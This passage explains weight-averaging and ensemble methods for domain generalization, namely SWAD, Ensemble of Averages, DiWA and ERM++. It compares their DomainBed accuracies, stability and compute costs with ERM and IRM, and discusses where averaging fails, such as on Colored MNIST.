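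Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used this formula to split the expected squared error of a combined model into the variance above plus $b^2$, where the bias $b$ is the gap between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible runs. Suppose the correct answer is 1, the average prediction is 0.6, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\rho=0.5$. A single model has an expected squared error of $0.16+0.04=0.20$. Averaging six models lowers the variance from 0.04 to 0.023 and the error to 0.183. Even infinitely many models would lower the error only to 0.18, because averaging removes neither the bias nor the variation that the runs share.

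### When averaging weights works

An ensemble of 20 networks needs 20 passes to classify one image, while a network with averaged weights needs one. If the models' weights $\theta_i$ lie close to their average $\bar\theta$, the two methods give nearly the same prediction. Expanding each model's prediction around $\bar\theta$ gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i f(\theta_i)\approx f(\bar\theta)+\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta)^\top H\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta),$$

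where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the prediction. The first-order terms cancel because the deviations from an average add up to zero.

If the weights are far apart, the approximation can fail completely. For example, suppose a network has two weights, $(u,v)$, and outputs $uvx$. The weights $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ both give $4x$, but their average, $(0,0)$, always gives zero. Weight averaging therefore needs models in one connected region of low loss, where the points on the straight line between them also work well. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights often meet this condition.

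Ramé and colleagues combined 20 runs on Office-Home, with art as the test domain. A single chosen ERM model had an accuracy of 62.9 ± 1.3%.

| How the 20 runs differed | Averaged weights | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same initial classifier, narrow hyperparameter ranges | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 66.1 ± 0.1 |
| Different initial classifiers, narrow ranges | 65.0 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.3 |
| Same initial classifier, DomainBed's wide ranges | 56.6 ± 0.9 | 64.3 ± 0.4 |

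Using different initial classifiers improved the ensemble but made the averaged network worse. The wide hyperparameter ranges hurt both, partly because they include poor settings, but hurt weight averaging far more. Averaging the weights from a standard DomainBed search would therefore be risky without narrowing the search first.

### Fluctuations within a single run

Test accuracy varies within a run as well as between runs. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, trained ResNet-50 on three of the four camera locations in TerraIncognita and tracked its accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images from the training locations was steady, while accuracy at the fourth location fluctuated widely. The step at which training stops can therefore change the test result substantially, with little sign of this in validation accuracy.

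Arpit and colleagues then kept a moving average of the weights from every training step, starting at step 100, and used the averaged network for validation and testing. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the ranking of a run's checkpoints by validation accuracy matched their ranking by test accuracy. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The table gives a selection of their results.

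| Test domain | Ordinary weights | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita, location 100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| TerraIncognita, location 38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| TerraIncognita, location 43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| TerraIncognita, location 46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Office-Home, art | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| PACS, photographs | 0.09 | −0.38 |

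With averaging, the rank correlation between validation and test accuracy rose in 19 of 22 test domains. Part of the rise probably comes from smoothness alone. A moving average changes slowly, so validation and test accuracy may both climb steadily, and any two steadily rising curves have a rank correlation of 1. Smoother curves are still useful, because stopping somewhat early or late matters less. When Arpit and colleagues varied training length on TerraIncognita from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the selected model's accuracy was also more stable with averaging.

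Validation accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly across independent runs on PACS and TerraIncognita, with or without the moving average, so choosing between runs remained a problem. Arpit and colleagues therefore combined the runs instead of choosing one. Their Ensemble of Averages takes six runs with different seeds, data splits and hyperparameters, keeps a moving average of the weights in each, and averages the six networks' outputs.

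### SWAD and the argument from flat minima

In *SWAD* (stochastic weight averaging densely), Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) also averaged weights along one run, but used the validation loss to decide which steps to include.

1. Train with ERM and check the validation loss at regular intervals.
2. Start averaging when the loss first fails to improve over three successive checks.
3. Include the weights from every training step.
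4. Stop when the loss has stayed more than 30% above its value at the start for six checks (20% on VLCS), a sign of overfitting.

Cha and colleagues justified the method by the shape of the loss. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They proved that the error in a new domain is at most the sum of three terms: the worst training loss within a given distance of the weights, a measure of how much the domains differ, and a term that depends on the sample size. A flat minimum keeps the first term small. The proof assumes that the same input has the same label in every domain, so it does not cover Colored MNIST, where the label for a given digit and colour changes between domains.

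Ramé and colleagues doubted that flatness explains the gains from weight averaging. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for flat minima directly, found minima at least roughly as flat as those from a moving average, but its test accuracy was lower. In Cha and colleagues' results, adding sharpness-aware minimisation to SWAD lowered average accuracy from 66.9% to 65.5%. Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging helps because it reduces variance, as an ensemble does. This would also explain the gains from ordinary ensembles, which do not search for flat minima.

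### DiWA and ERM++

Checkpoints from one run share their initial weights, hyperparameters and order of examples, so their errors are strongly correlated. Diverse weight averaging (DiWA), introduced by Ramé and colleagues, averages weights from independent runs to lower that correlation. All runs start from the same pretrained network and the same final layer, and their hyperparameters are drawn from narrow ranges. One version averages the weights from every run. Another ranks the runs by validation accuracy and adds each one to the average only if the averaged network's validation accuracy does not fall.

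In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) improved several parts of ordinary training at once. ERM++ chooses the length of training automatically, then retrains on the training and validation data together. It starts from better pretrained weights, trains the new final layer before the rest of the network, and keeps a moving average of the weights. It also updates certain running statistics inside the network, which DomainBed kept fixed.

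The table compares these methods with single models from DomainBed, using source validation and ResNet-50 throughout.

| Method | Runs combined | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| IRM | 1 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
| V-REx | 1 | 84.9 | 78.3 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 61.9 |
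| CORAL | 1 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.6 |
| Moving average | 1 | 87.5 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 66.5 |
| SWAD | 1 | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| Ensemble of Averages | 6 | 88.6 | 79.1 | 72.5 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 68.0 |
| DiWA | 60 | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| ERM++ | 1 | 89.8 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 68.9 |

CORAL, the best of DomainBed's 13 competitors, gained 1.3 points over ERM on these five datasets, and the averaging methods gained 3.2 to 5.6 points. On PACS and Office-Home, SWAD's leads over ERM are more than eleven times their standard errors, so chance cannot explain them.

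These results qualify the claim that nothing beats ERM. DomainBed compared training objectives by testing one selected model from each search, and averaging improves on that model without changing the objective. These methods improved considerably on DomainBed's ERM baseline, but they made little or no use of the domain labels that IRM depends on.

Averaging also helps in familiar domains, so part of its benefit is not specific to new ones. Arpit and colleagues also pooled all the domains of Office-Home and tested on held-out images from the same pool. Averaging raised accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6%, a larger gain than the four points it added in new domains. But Cha and colleagues found that some techniques help only on familiar data. On PACS, CutMix, which trains on images made by combining parts of two others, raised accuracy by a point in the training domains and lowered it by 1.5 points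 in new ones.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Cha and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet, where DomainBed had used 5,000. The longer training alone raised ERM from 40.9% to 44.0%. All four groups also changed DomainBed's hyperparameter search, either by narrowing it or by using default values. The gains are smaller when measured against ERM with similar training:

- SWAD gains 2.7 points over Cha and colleagues' own ERM, instead of 3.6;
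- the Ensemble of Averages gains 4.0 over Arpit and colleagues' ERM, instead of 4.7;
- DiWA gains 2.4 over ERM with the same initial classifier, instead of 4.7.

DiWA's gain is smaller because its runs began from a better starting point. Ramé and colleagues first trained the final layer alone and began every run from the result, which raised ERM from 64.6% to 65.6%. With this start, a moving average of the weights from one run reached 67.1%, and averaging the weights of 60 runs reached 68.0%. A single run's moving average therefore achieved about three fifths of DiWA's gain over ERM from the same start.

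Removing the moving average from ERM++ lowered its mean accuracy from 68.9% to 65.9%, the largest drop from removing any single component. (The accuracies listed for each dataset average only 63.9%, probably because of a misprint in the PACS figure.) Using the standard pretrained weights lowered the mean to 67.6%, and leaving out the final retraining on all the data lowered it to 67.7%. The retraining gives ERM++ a quarter more training images than the other methods. Teterwak and colleagues consider this fair because the other methods also use the validation data, though only for tuning.

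The amount of computing these methods need depends on whether one counts the hyperparameter search. DomainBed trains 20 models per repetition and discards 19 of them. DiWA with 20 runs keeps them all, so it needs no extra training, and it reaches 67.6%. DiWA with 60 runs pools the models from all three repetitions. Teterwak and colleagues estimate that this takes 15 times as much computing as a shorter version of ERM++, which reached 68.4%. The full version of ERM++ takes up to four times as much as the shorter one. At prediction time, a six-model ensemble needs six times as much computing as a single network, while SWAD, DiWA and ERM++ need no more than plain ERM.

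The 60-run version of DiWA and the six-run ensemble each pooled all their runs into one combined model per test domain, so their scores have no error bars and their stability is unknown. Measuring it would require several separate sets of runs.

Pretraining can matter more than any of these methods. With a transformer in place of ResNet-50, ERM++ averaged 65.3% after pretraining on ImageNet and 78.6% after pretraining on 142 million curated images. Web-scale collections may also contain the test images. Teterwak and colleagues took samples of 200 images from PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet and found copies of 7.5% to 9% of them in LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images.

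### Whether averaging makes results more stable

On TerraIncognita, the reported ± error was 1.8 points for DomainBed's ERM and 0.3 for SWAD. A narrower hyperparameter search may account for part of this difference, because Arpit and colleagues reported an error of only 0.2 for ERM without averaging on the same dataset after fixing the learning rate and batch size.

Ramé and colleagues provide a better comparison because they took ERM and the moving average from the same search. With a randomly initialised classifier, the errors on the five datasets, in the order of the table, were 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 points for ERM and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 points for the moving average. The moving average had a smaller spread on four datasets and an equal spread on the fifth. Ramé and colleagues call these figures standard deviations in one place and standard errors in another, but this does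 not affect the comparison. As they averaged more runs, accuracy on Office-Home rose and its spread fell, with about ten runs giving most of the gain.

### Where averaging fails

All five datasets mainly have diversity shift. Ramé and colleagues argue that this shift increases the variance between runs, because the training data constrain a model's predictions less on unfamiliar inputs. A correlation shift instead increases the bias, which averaging does not remove if every run has learned the same rule, such as that red means 1.

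Their results on Colored MNIST support this. In the domain where colour is right only 10% of the time, ERM with oracle selection scored 21.5 ± 1.9%. The moving average scored 10.2 ± 0.0%, an ensemble of 20 models 9.9 ± 0.0%, and the average of 20 models' weights 10.6 ± 0.1%. Averaging removed nearly all the spread because it made every repetition follow the colour. IRM with oracle selection is far less stable but scores much higher, at 58.5 ± 3.3%. However, oracle selection has few models to choose from when a method combines all the runs, and under source validation IRM also scores about 10%.

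### Combinations with invariance penalties

None of the four papers combined averaging with IRM or V-REx. Cha and colleagues added SWAD to CORAL and reached 67.3%, compared with 66.9% for SWAD with ERM. On the art domain of Office-Home, Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of 20 runs trained with ERM, CORAL or Mixup, which blends pairs of images. The mixture scored 68.4 ± 0.4%, compared with 67.3 ± 0.2% for ERM runs alone, so different objectives can add useful variety. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) uses an ensemble within IRM, but it combines classifiers for different domains in a single run, so it does not average out differences between seeds.

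A simple calculation suggests when it would help to combine IRM runs. Suppose that some runs on Colored MNIST end at the digit predictor $0.5X_1$ and the others at the colour predictor $0.7X_2$. When digit and colour disagree, the averaged prediction follows the digit only if more than $0.7/1.2$, or about 58%, of the runs use it. Otherwise the ensemble follows the colour and scores 10% at test.

| Chance that a run uses the digit | Single run, mean ± standard deviation | Ensemble of 20, mean ± standard deviation |
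|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55.5 ± 29.8 | 67.6 ± 20.6 |
| 40% | 36.0 ± 31.8 | 13.7 ± 15.0 |

The ensemble is more stable in both cases, but it is more accurate only when most runs succeed. Krueger and colleagues found few settings that worked in their search on harder versions of Colored MNIST. If all the runs from such a search were averaged, the failed runs would outweigh the few good ones. Averaging reruns of one good setting could help, but someone would first have to find that setting without using test data.

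### Work from 2025 and 2026

To get the benefits of averaging with less computing, *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) trains a single network while temporarily swapping many of its weights for the pretrained ones. The paper compares this method with ensembles and weight averages of 18 models on DomainBed's five photograph and drawing datasets, and reports the extra computing each method needs relative to ERM.

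For data that change over time, *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) averages the weights of networks that are each strongest on a different period, giving more influence to those expected to suit the future period. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) instead averages the importance given to each training example. Methods that reweight examples to remove misleading correlations can have very variable results, and this averaging reduces the variance.

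Single-run ERM remains a common baseline, although the averaging methods of 2021 are much stronger. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS scores of 83.8 ± 0.8% for ERM and 81.1 ± 0.5% for IRM. SWAD, which averages the checkpoints of one ordinary run, had reached 88.1% with ResNet-50 in 2021. A new method can therefore beat ERM by four points on this dataset without beating SWAD.
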